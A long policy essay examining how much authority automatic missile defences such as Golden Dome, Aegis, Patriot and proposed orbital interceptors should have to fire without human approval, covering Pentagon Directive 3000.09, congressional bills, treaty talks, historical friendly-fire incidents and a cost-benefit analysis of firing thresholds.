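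A ship could get that second track from a satellite or another ship. Golden Dome's planners want to go much further and connect "any sensor, any shooter", as the 2025 slides put it. A destroyer could then launch an interceptor at a missile its own radar had never detected. A captain asked to approve such a shot would have to trust equipment that belonged to someone else, and might not know if part of it was broken. The Gettysburg's watch team did not even know that their own ship's identification system had failed.

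The network would also make it less clear who must authorise a shot. A destroyer's captain can fire in self-defence without asking anyone, but a missile heading for a city hundreds of kilometres away doesn't threaten the ship. If Golden Dome's software assigns that missile to the destroyer, the authority to fire has to come from the homeland's chain of command. That authority could be a standing order to the captain, approval from a headquarters, or a rule in the software. The officials who want a seamless defence have not said which of these they would use.

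### The Star Wars argument of 1984 and 1985

American officials also had this argument after President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983. The plan, which the press called Star Wars, was to stop thousands of Soviet nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in orbit that would attack them in the boost phase.

In April 1984 senators asked who would order those weapons to fire. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, acknowledged that there might be no time to consult the President and that a computer might have to decide. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President this. Keyworth had not done so. When Senator Joseph Biden said the President might make a mistake, Cooper suggested that technology might prevent one. Biden replied that he was now convinced Cooper should not run the programme.

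The dispute in 1985 was about whether anyone could trust the software. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative on computing for battle management. He argued that programmers could not know in advance what weapons and decoys the Soviet Union would use, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. He also argued that the battle would be too short for people to step in or correct errors in the program.

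The rest of the panel disagreed with Parnas and reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the defence into parts that could work with little coordination. Guetlein told Congress that Golden Dome's components would be able to operate independently, but he also wants Patriot, THAAD and Aegis to act as a single system. The panel's advice favours independent operation, because a fault in one independent part is less likely to spread to the others.

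The senators wanted an elected official to decide whether to fire, while Parnas worried that the software would miscalculate. Keeping the President in charge would have satisfied many of the senators but not Parnas, since the President would have approved shots based on tracks from the same untested software. Even perfect software would not have resolved the senators' concern. In 1987 Congress acted on that concern by barring command systems that would let a boost-phase defence open fire without a human decision.

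Parnas's case is weaker today for defences such as Patriot and Aegis, because they have been used against real missiles and engineers have corrected their software between attacks. It remains strong for defence against a large nuclear attack on the United States, which would probably come only once. Computers can now simulate far more attacks than they could in 1985, but the simulations still depend on assumptions about what the enemy will do. Rehearsals would help most with what planners can know in advance, such as how the system should treat a satellite launch or an airliner.

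The successor to these early plans was Brilliant Pebbles, a proposed constellation of small interceptors that the Pentagon cancelled in the 1990s. Each interceptor would have found and attacked missiles by itself, but only after people on the ground had released the constellation, which would have been a form of level 2. The 2025 slides mention Brilliant Pebbles as evidence that better technology has made interceptors in orbit feasible. Golden Dome's officials could also require people to release the constellation first, though this would leave less time to intercept missiles in their boost phase.

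### Who has proposed what

Holmes and Lozano, who are responsible for parts of these programmes, describe systems that keep people in at least some decisions. Guetlein also starts with people in the decisions but keeps full automation as an option. Porter and Biltgen, who would not have to answer for a wrong launch, are more willing to describe a machine that fires without approval. For interceptors in orbit, Gopalaswamy and Dant would use rules that people write and rehearse in advance. *Decisions without deciders*, in The Space Review, warns that when space systems of any kind follow such rules, software may act before any accountable person can reconstruct the decision. An automatic defence would therefore need to keep records at least as good as those that let investigators correct the first account of the Vincennes incident.

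The levels below are the closest match for what each person described.

| Proposal | Setting | Level | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guetlein, September 2026: "100% human-in-the-loop" | Golden Dome in peacetime | 1 or 2 | Who approves, and whether they approve single shots or groups |
| Guetlein, August and September 2026: more automation, up to full | Golden Dome as a threat accelerates | Up to 3 or 4 | Who changes the setting, on what evidence, and whether anyone can stop a shot |
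| Holmes, February 2026: AI presents options | Golden Dome | 1 or 2 | Which decision-makers, and how many |
| Hegseth, June 2026: system "autonomously" destroyed its targets | Test against drones and cruise missiles | Apparently 3 or 4 | Whether a person approved the shots |
| Official plans for interceptors in orbit | Boost phase and later | Not stated | Who gives permission, and what happens if contact is lost |
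| Porter, August 2025: decisions without human input | Golden Dome's battle management | 4, or 3 if a person can halt it | Whether a person can halt it |
| Biltgen, August 2025: "full auto mode" | Some situations | 3 or 4 | Which situations |
| Wald, August 2025: people "on the loop" | Fire control | 3 by name, 1 or 2 as described | Whether a person approves the recommendation |
| Gopalaswamy and Dant, October 2026: rules written in advance | Interceptors in orbit | 4 | Who writes the rules |
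| Lozano, March 2025: software returns some decisions to people | Army defences, drawing on Guam | Mixed | Which decisions |
| Navy plans: better sensors, interceptors and software | Aegis against hypersonic missiles | 1 to 3, using existing settings | Which setting captains would use |

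## What weapons policy, legislation and treaty talks allow

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, does not forbid a missile defence from firing without human approval. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use, but most defences of ships and bases are exempt. The exemption suits a gun like Phalanx but is a poor fit for interceptors in orbit.

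The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it, and committees in both houses of Congress have proposed rules of their own.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its targets and fire at them with no more input from an operator. Weapons that an operator can override also count, so the definition covers both level 3 (firing unless stopped) and level 4 (firing under preset rules). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, even if a computer finds them, ranks them and times the shots. Level 1 (approval of each shot) is always semi-autonomous.

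A defence operating at level 2, group approval, may or may not count as autonomous under the directive. The glossary describes a specific target group as discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and excludes general classes and types of target. An officer who approves fire on the 20 missiles on the screen has therefore selected a specific group. If the officer instead approves fire on every cruise missile that comes from the east in the next ten minutes, the order covers a general class of target, and a defence that carries it out is acting autonomously.

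It is harder to say whether an officer's approval of a group covers missiles that appear just afterwards. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a similar problem with drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that has since scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A missile defence could avoid the problem by firing only at the tracks the officer approved and requiring a new approval for any others. That is practical for a crew with 74 seconds, as in the example of the slow sea-skimming missiles, but much less so for one with 13.

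### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to a Congressional Research Service primer, which Danzin reproduces in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. On this reading, people must decide how, when, where and why they will use the weapon, but they need not control it manually.

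An Aegis captain who tests the firing rules for weeks and switches them on during an attack clearly meets this standard. A commander who switches on a constellation of interceptors and leaves it on for years has also decided how and why to use it, though long before any particular shot. The directive does not settle whether that is enough. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates. The vague wording lets one policy cover both a gun and a satellite, but makes it hard to show that any design breaks the rule.

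Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that fires without further human input, and it allows the Pentagon to field such weapons. A colonel in the counter-drone office made much the same mistake in 2021.

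### Senior review

Unless an exemption applies, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

The officials have to confirm that the weapon will complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator. They also check how the design accounts for risks to anything other than the target. Before the weapon is fielded, they need evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The testing condition would probably be the hardest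 for Golden Dome to meet because, as David Parnas pointed out in 1985, nobody can stage a full-scale nuclear attack to test the software.

Under the directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous. General Guetlein's promise that people would fully control Golden Dome in peacetime would therefore not exempt it from review if operators could also switch it to full automation. The Pentagon couldn't avoid review by calling the interceptors prototypes either, because the directive treats any operational use as fielding, including use of a weapon from a prototyping project.

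Formal development begins after the preliminary design review for most smaller programmes, and at a decision point called Milestone B for major ones. The 12 companies developing space-based interceptors have passed a first test of their designs and components. If the Pentagon treats that test as the preliminary design review, the first senior approval is due about now.

The directive requires review of a weapon outside the exemptions but does not prohibit it. The three officials could approve an interceptor that fires from orbit with nobody able to stop it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive excluded the weapon's legal review from such waivers. The 2023 directive dropped that exclusion from the waiver clause, but another part of it still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

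The 1987 law on boost-phase defences was stricter, because it required a human decision and a deputy secretary can't waive an act of Congress.

### How the exemption changed

The exemption covers human-supervised autonomous weapons that provide "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and its 2023 revision both use that phrase, but the wording around it changed.

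| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | Anything except people | "Materiel targets" |
| Bases | Static defence of "manned installations" | Static defence of installations with personnel, including by weapons located elsewhere on a network |
| Ships and vehicles | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | Onboard or networked defence of platforms with people on board |
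| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not covered | Covered by a separate exemption |

The first change is less important than it looks. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revision also removed "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but both versions define an operator as a person. The Pentagon's dictionary defines "materiel" as military equipment, including ships and aircraft, so a crewed fighter would probably count as a materiel target.

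The addition of networks matters most for missile defence. The 2012 exemption covered a destroyer automatically defending itself, but did not clearly cover it automatically defending the carrier next to it. The 2023 wording clearly covers that too. This makes military sense because ships and batteries that share a plan waste fewer interceptors.

The 2023 revision also dropped a rule about lost communications. In 2012 the Pentagon barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior review. But the current policy leaves reviewers to decide whether to allow this, which matters greatly for uncrewed launchers and interceptors in orbit.

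### Applying the exemption

| Condition | Ship's gun | Patriot battery at a base | Regional network | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator can intervene | By design, though often too late for the first burst | Yes, the crew can abort an interceptor in flight | Yes, but it may be unclear who | Only while the radio link works |
| Materiel targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rocket is military |
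| Local defence | Yes | Yes | Doubtful over long distances | No |
| Time-critical or saturation attack | Yes | Yes, against ballistic missiles | Depends on the attack | Yes |
| Protects an installation or platform with people | The ship | The base | Bases and ships, but probably not cities | Not in the ordinary sense |
| Senior review | Exempt | Exempt | Partly exempt | Required |

#### A ship's gun

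Phalanx meets almost every condition, since it defends a crewed ship against missiles that leave little time to react. Supervision is the least certain condition. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose design lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but sets no minimum time for doing so. If a missile flies at 1 kilometre per second and the gun can reach it 2 kilometres away, the operator has 2 seconds, too few to stop the first burst. The shot is at level 4, but the operator could still stop the gun before it turned to another target.

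That is enough when the gun fires at an enemy missile, because the first burst does no unacceptable damage, but a first burst at a friendly jet may kill the crew. The definition also concerns the weapon's design, not how quickly a crew reacts, so the Gettysburg's slow ceasefire order would not have changed how the directive classified its weapons.

#### A Patriot battery at a base

A Patriot battery in automatic mode also qualifies for the exemption as long as it protects a base from ballistic missiles, because its crew can stop an engagement and it defends only a small area. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the battery, so the same equipment may not qualify in another role.

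If a commander moves the battery to protect a city, the city probably would not count as an "installation". The directive does not define the word, but in ordinary military language it means something like a base, a depot or a port. Senior commanders must get specific approval before using an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, so they would probably need it to defend the city in automatic mode. It is unclear whether they would also need it in semi-automatic mode, where a person approves every shot, because the battery would still have an automatic mode.

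#### A regional network

When defences are networked, it is unclear how far "local" extends. The exemption's 2023 wording appears to cover a battery that automatically protects another base 30 kilometres away. It does not fit a case in which Golden Dome's software assigns a destroyer to intercept a missile heading for a city hundreds of kilometres away, because the destroyer, though a crewed platform, is not defending itself or another platform.

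It may also be unclear who the supervising operator is. One ship may supply the track, software at a headquarters may choose the interceptor, and a second ship may launch it. There may be nobody who can both see the evidence and stop the launch.

The directive applies to weapon systems, and Just Security argues that this focus will become harder to maintain as militaries connect individual weapons into larger networks. The directive exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, so a programme office might argue that command-and-control software is exempt. That argument would be weak if the software could order a launch by itself, but much stronger if each crew still had to approve its own shots.

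The attack must also be time-critical or a saturation attack. A single warhead that coasts through space for 20 minutes is hard to describe as either. A salvo of hundreds might saturate the defence even though each missile leaves plenty of time to respond.

#### Interceptors in orbit

Interceptors in orbit easily meet the condition about time, because a boost-phase defence has to act within seconds. They might also meet the condition about supervision. In the earlier illustrative case, an interceptor flies for up to 135 seconds, so an operator who couldn't stop the launch might still be able to order the interceptor to miss, if the radio link works and someone recognises the mistake.

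The interceptors do not meet the condition about local defence, because they would attack rockets above other countries' territory to protect a whole continent, and the satellites that carry them would have nobody on board. They therefore seem to need senior review unless a person selects the particular missiles to attack and the system has no other mode. An official could argue that the constellation is a networked defence of the many staffed installations in the United States, but on that reading the word "local" would not exclude anything.

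### The case for and against exempting defences

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The directive's exemption closely matches the features he later found in existing automatic defences, which protected people, targeted objects and had operators nearby. By 2012 the US Navy had used the Phalanx gun for more than 30 years. Requiring three senior officials to review each new version of such a gun would have taken up their time on a familiar weapon.

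Most of the directive still applies to exempt weapons. Lawyers must review the weapons, engineers must test them realistically and give operators clear information about the system's status, and the services must train crews. Clear status information would have been useful on the Gettysburg, where the sailors on watch did not know that their identification equipment had failed.

Another argument for the exemption is that it allows faster updates. Weapons that aren't exempt need a new review, even after approval, if their algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The Missile Defense Agency updates its systems often, even during a war. If a major update to a ship's defences had to wait for approval from senior officials in Washington, the crew might have to use old software against a new missile.

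Critics can answer that defensive weapons have already killed people on their own side. In 2003, Patriot batteries that were defending people and meant to hit missiles shot down the Tornado and Lieutenant White's jet. Limiting a weapon to materiel targets restricts what its users intend to hit, but it doesn't prevent misidentification, and both batteries mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. A senior review would have had to consider risks to anything other than the target, and a reviewer might have asked why the rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a landing aircraft.

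That argument has limits, because three senior officials are unlikely to examine individual classification rules. The crew also approved the shot at the Tornado. A weapon that always needs such approval is semi-autonomous and therefore also exempt from senior review, so a review required only for autonomous weapons would miss many of the mistakes described in the accident inquiries. More testing around friendly aircraft would address those mistakes more directly, with or without senior officials.

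Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic object to the policy more broadly. They want transparent Pentagon reviews, limits on waivers and national laws on autonomous weapons. Transparency is a greater concern for exempt weapons, because the directive requires the Pentagon to record why a weapon qualifies for an exemption but not to publish that record. Outsiders may therefore never learn how broadly officials interpret "local".

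The 2023 revision also extended the exemptions to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against other equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot. Automatic fire is harder to justify for a drone than for a crewed ship, because a mistaken shot could kill someone in either case but only the ship has a crew to protect.

The exemption is easiest to defend for ships and bases, where its conditions have a clear meaning. The Pentagon could define "local" and "installation" so that the exemption covers only ships and bases, and everything else requires review. It could also specify how much time an operator must have for a weapon to count as supervised.

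### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The order implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. In his January memo, Hegseth also called for an "AI-first" fighting force, NOTUS reported.

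Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company, and the dispute became a legal battle.

How much such a restriction would affect missile defence depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Under the directive's definition, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon whenever it is in automatic mode, so a restriction on every autonomous weapon would cover a gun the US Navy has relied on for decades. A restriction on only unsupervised weapons would exclude most ship and base defences but could cover interceptors in orbit. Just Security cites the dispute as a reason to settle the definitions, because people on different sides use the same words for different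 weapons.

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot long predate large language models and can fire without them, so the outcome would not change how they fire today. It could matter if the Pentagon used such a model to classify tracks or assign interceptors, as in one research proposal. The Pentagon would then have good reason to worry that the supplier could switch off or restrict the model during an attack. The supplier might also know of weaknesses that would make the model unsafe for identifying aircraft.

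### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June and which covers AI in national security, gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year. The memorandum also requires agencies, with some exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations write that many people saw this as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

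The memorandum does not mention missile defence. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That is looser than the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, because corrective action could come after the damage. An interceptor that nobody could stop might meet the memorandum's definition if operators could shut down the rest of the constellation after the first mistake. If the Pentagon used this definition in the new directive, more of Golden Dome could qualify as supervised.

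Experts disagreed about how much would change. One told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change and that it made sense to update the directive as technology developed. Jack Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policy debates, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

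In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or AI systems that recommend targets. That question is broader than the directive's senior review and would include a Patriot crew that approves a shot because the computer has labelled a friendly aircraft a missile.

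Gallego also asked how the Pentagon would stop an enemy from manipulating these systems to cause friendly fire, and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wrote that such an incident could lead a host country to restrict American access to its bases. If a missile-defence battery mistakenly shot down an aircraft, the United States could therefore lose the battery's site as well as the aircraft. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, but Hegseth's office had not replied when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter.

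The Pentagon had until 3 September 2026 to issue the new directive. As of early December, there is no public report that it has done so, and the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it. Some of the new rules may also stay secret, because the June memorandum called for a classified annex.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with autonomous weapons. A memo of 30 November set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and start operating by October 2027. The milestones reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) include choosing a commander and creating careers in robotics, but not issuing a new directive.

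Faster approval of counter-drone weapons could affect defences more directly. In November Hegseth reissued guidance meant to speed it up, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. An exempt weapon skips senior review and goes through only the ordinary approval process. If officials speed up that process by cutting tests, an automatic counter-drone gun could reach a base with fewer checks, even if Directive 3000.09 does not change.

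### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's requirement for human judgement into law and keep the senior review process. The committee also supports the military's use of autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, Liang reports.

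The bill is more specific about supervision than the directive is. It would require that human operators can supervise a weapon and stop an engagement, and that the weapon has a fail-safe allowing manual control. An Aegis ship already meets these conditions because its crew can turn a key. An interceptor in orbit could have a stop command, but manual control would be of little use when an operator has only seconds to guide it towards a rocket.

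Weapons would also have to record the data and logic they used to select targets. These records would help investigators if an automatic defence fired on the wrong aircraft, as the ship's recordings did after the Vincennes disaster. The Pentagon would have to store reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. Reports of near misses, such as the Gettysburg's second shot, would make it easier to estimate how often a system misidentifies aircraft.

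A proposal before Congress would give the Pentagon's testing office the additional job of checking that these weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request, which Congress must also consider, would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

Another provision would ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not cover a non-nuclear interceptor fired at a nuclear missile. Golden Dome could therefore fire automatically at incoming warheads, but a person would have to decide whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

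The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the decisions to the Pentagon. A future defense secretary who wanted to relax the rules could do so under the House version by changing the directive, while relaxing many of the Senate's requirements would take another act of Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that AI policy can be out of date within six months, which is an argument for the more flexible House version. Horowitz thought it would be useful for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

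Congress does not appear to have enacted a final version of the policy bill. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill, still referred to the policy bill by its Senate number, S. 4784. The spending bill would provide $9.4 billion for Golden Dome and an extra $170 million for air and missile defence software. Congress could therefore fund the software before deciding how much authority to give it.

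### Treaty talks and defences aimed at objects

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 the United Nations' New Agenda for Peace called for a binding agreement by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Negotiators were still discussing a draft text, including its definitions, in 2025. In July 2026 Just Security judged that the talks had made modest progress but not met their main goals, partly because countries disagreed about what they were trying to ban.

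A ban that used the Pentagon's definition would cover Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode. Many countries own such defences and so have a strong reason to want a narrower definition or an exception. An exception could distinguish weapons that target objects from weapons that target people. A gun that shoots down missiles would then face fewer restrictions than a drone that searches for soldiers.

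The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed rules for autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to prohibit those that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would permit others with limits on their targets, the area and duration of their use, and how people supervise them. Its suggested limits include using them only against objects that are military by nature and only where there are no civilians.

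A ship's gun in the open sea could meet these conditions fairly easily. A Patriot battery near a civilian airport would have more difficulty because, although it would target military objects, airliners would be flying nearby. Interceptors in orbit would operate over most of the world for years, and not every rising rocket is military. The Red Cross's proposals would not necessarily ban such interceptors, but it would be hard to design a constellation that satisfied them and could still fire within seconds.

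Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, which could leave room for missile defences. By early 2024, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to a Congressional Research Service primer. The United States did not support a ban, and had argued in a 2018 paper that automatically identifying and engaging targets could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

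That argument is plausible when the computer can identify the target more reliably than a person can, as the Vincennes's computers might have done, but weaker when the computer misidentifies the target, as it did with the Tornado. A treaty that exempted all weapons aimed at objects would treat both cases alike, because each crew believed it was firing at a military target.

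## What a wrong launch would cost and how to buy time

People who favour automatic fire can accept that a machine will sometimes misidentify its target, as Patriot did in 2003, and still argue that holding fire is the worse mistake, because it may let a missile destroy a city, whereas a mistaken launch wastes an interceptor worth a few million dollars. This is the strongest argument for delegation because it doesn't depend on the machine being more accurate than a person.

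### The argument from unequal costs

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A mistaken shot costs the defender one interceptor.
2. A missile that gets through can cost a ship, a base or a city.
3. Any of those losses is so much worse than a wasted interceptor that the defender should fire even at an object that probably isn't a missile.
4. A person who has to approve the shot will sometimes hesitate too long, and a machine won't.
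5. The machine should therefore have the authority to fire.

A simple formula shows how far premise 3 goes. If p is the chance that the object is a missile, the defender should fire when:

p × k × H > c + (1 − p) × W

H is the harm the missile would do, k the chance that the interceptor stops it, c the cost of the interceptor, and W the harm from hitting something else. The table uses round, illustrative figures and a k of 70 per cent. It leaves out c where lives are at stake.

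| Situation | Harm from a missile | Harm from a mistaken shot | Fire if the chance of a missile is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship, nothing else nearby | $2 billion ship | $4 million interceptor | 0.3% |
| Warship, airliner nearby | 30 sailors | 200 people on the airliner | 90% |
| City facing a nuclear missile, airliner nearby | 500,000 people | 200 people on the airliner | 0.06% |

Over the open sea, premise 1 is true. If radar shows something approaching a warship at three times the speed of sound and nothing friendly is in range, the captain should fire even if the contact is almost certainly a radar fault. If an airliner is nearby, the captain should fire only when nearly sure that the contact is a missile.

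For a nuclear missile, the argument seems to hold even when a wrong launch could destroy an airliner, but only if the defence faces the choice once. A homeland defence would face it every day. If it fired at objects with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being missiles, it would hit 999 harmless objects, on average, for every missile, and the government would switch it off long before a missile came.

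Premise 2 overstates the loss when a defence has several layers, because a later layer may stop what an earlier one let through. Lamb (2026) says in *Golden Dome* that the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California have failed half their tests. If they stopped half the warheads in a real attack, which is probably generous, the expected loss from holding fire in the boost phase would fall by half.

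An interceptor is also worth more than its price when few are left. Suppose a ship has one left and there is a 60 per cent chance that a missile will arrive before the ship can reload. Firing now at a doubtful object makes sense only if that object is more than 60 per cent likely to be an equally dangerous missile. A machine that still followed the 0.3 per cent rule would fire its last interceptor at a decoy.

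Over land, even a shot at a real missile can kill people on the ground. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and for some hours governments had to consider whether Russia had attacked a NATO member. Polish and NATO officials concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile.

A boost-phase interceptor could cause a much larger accident of this kind. According to the American Physical Society, a hit may stop the rocket but leave its nuclear warhead working, and the warhead then falls short of its target. A warhead fired by North Korea at the United States could explode in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States. The society adds that this would happen during a nuclear war and probably over a thinly populated area, so a government might accept the risk. That decision would be harder to justify to the country where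 the warhead fell.

Even where premises 1 to 3 hold, they support only a low threshold for firing, which a person can also apply. A captain can tell the crew to approve a shot at anything fast that comes from the north. The case for a machine depends on premise 4, and therefore on whether approval takes longer than the decision time. Approval may take too long for the ship with 13 seconds in the earlier example, but not for the one with 74 seconds.

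### A rocket of unknown purpose

Interceptors in orbit have the least time to act, and their mistakes could be the most serious. Suppose Russia launches a satellite on a converted solid-fuel missile during a crisis with the United States, while American interceptors in orbit are set to fire under preset rules (level 4). The missile heads north towards a polar orbit, over the Arctic and roughly in the direction of North America.

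Stein and colleagues worked out the burn times of two Russian missiles from the user manuals of satellite launchers built from them. One of those launchers, the Dnepr, uses the same silos as the missile it was built from.

Within 45 seconds of the launch, American satellites have confirmed it and the computer has estimated the rocket's rough direction of flight. Lamb, who chaired the American Physical Society's study, would then allow another 30 seconds to work out whether the rocket is a short-range missile, a long-range missile or a satellite launcher, and whether a long-range missile is part of a test or an attack.

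An automatic system that skips this step fires at 45 seconds, when the rocket is still on its first stage and looks like the missile it was converted from. A defence that waited until 75 seconds might detect the pause between stages. According to the manual for the other launcher, the Start-1, each stage burns for about a minute and the rocket coasts for 10 to 20 seconds before the next one ignites. An attacker in a hurry has little reason to add such a pause, but one who knew about the rule could add it anyway.

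Lamb estimates that the interceptor needs 45 to 75 seconds to reach the rocket, so it destroys the satellite between 90 seconds and two minutes after the launch, before the two governments have had time to speak to each other.

Russian officers would know that their rocket had stopped sending data, and they might have seen the interceptor's motor ignite in orbit. They could take this for an American malfunction, an attempt to keep Russia out of space or the first move in a larger attack. The American Physical Society points out that interceptors in orbit could also destroy satellites, possibly even those in the high orbits that many early-warning satellites use. Russia might therefore fear losing the satellites that would warn it of a nuclear strike.

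American officials could call Moscow to explain, but first they would have to find out why the system had fired.

Lamb warns that automating this decision increases the risk of accidental escalation to nuclear war. That risk is real, but using nuclear weapons would involve a separate decision, because the interceptor doesn't carry one and launching it is not an order to use one. Russia's leaders would have lost a satellite but would face no incoming warheads, so they could take hours to ask what had happened. The mistake would be most dangerous if it coincided with other bad news, such as a failed radar or an attack on a Russian ship.

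In January 1995 Russian officials had to make a similar judgement with less time. Scientists had launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for their country. A boost-phase defence that fires at 45 seconds would not have allowed time for this.

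The unequal-costs argument is hard to apply here because nobody knows how likely a mistaken shot is to start a war. Suppose it adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that kills 100 million people, or 100,000 deaths on average. To protect a city of 500,000, the defender should then fire only if the rocket is at least 22 per cent likely to be an attack. If the added chance is one in 100,000, the threshold drops to 0.3 per cent. An engineer can't choose between those two estimates of the risk of war, so a political leader would have to choose before anyone wrote the firing rule.

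### How an enemy could use the automatic mode

In November 1979 computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked with the satellites and radars, found no missiles and ended the alarm within minutes. An enemy who broke into Golden Dome's network could insert false tracks, and a system that fired within 45 seconds would leave no time for such a check. Requiring two independent sensors to agree would help, but waiting for both would use up part of the time available.

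That wouldn't help against a real rocket launched as bait. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching research rockets whose boosters imitate the heat of a DF-31, a Chinese long-range missile, to use up American interceptors. They expect a system with a shorter release time to be easier to fool this way. Whether trading rockets for interceptors would favour China depends on their prices. The lowest estimate Stein and colleagues give for an interceptor is $1.3 million, which they call a best case, while the American Physical Society's figures imply more than $20 million.

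An attacker could also fire some missiles as bait to open a gap in interceptor coverage. The American Physical Society estimates that orbiting interceptors would take about 200 seconds to restore coverage over a launch site. A missile like the Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds, so a second group of missiles could finish its boost phase before the replacements arrived. Stein and colleagues describe an attacker firing missiles from silos first, then mobile missiles through the gap. They think that if the interceptors were spread over many different orbits, the first missiles would thin the coverage rather than open a gap.

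An enemy that knows what makes operators switch to automatic mode can trigger the switch with exercises and cheap rockets, then send bait or wait for the system to make an embarrassing mistake. Or it can avoid every trigger and attack while each shot still needs approval. The United States could make the triggers harder to learn by changing them often, but its own operators would then find the system harder to predict.

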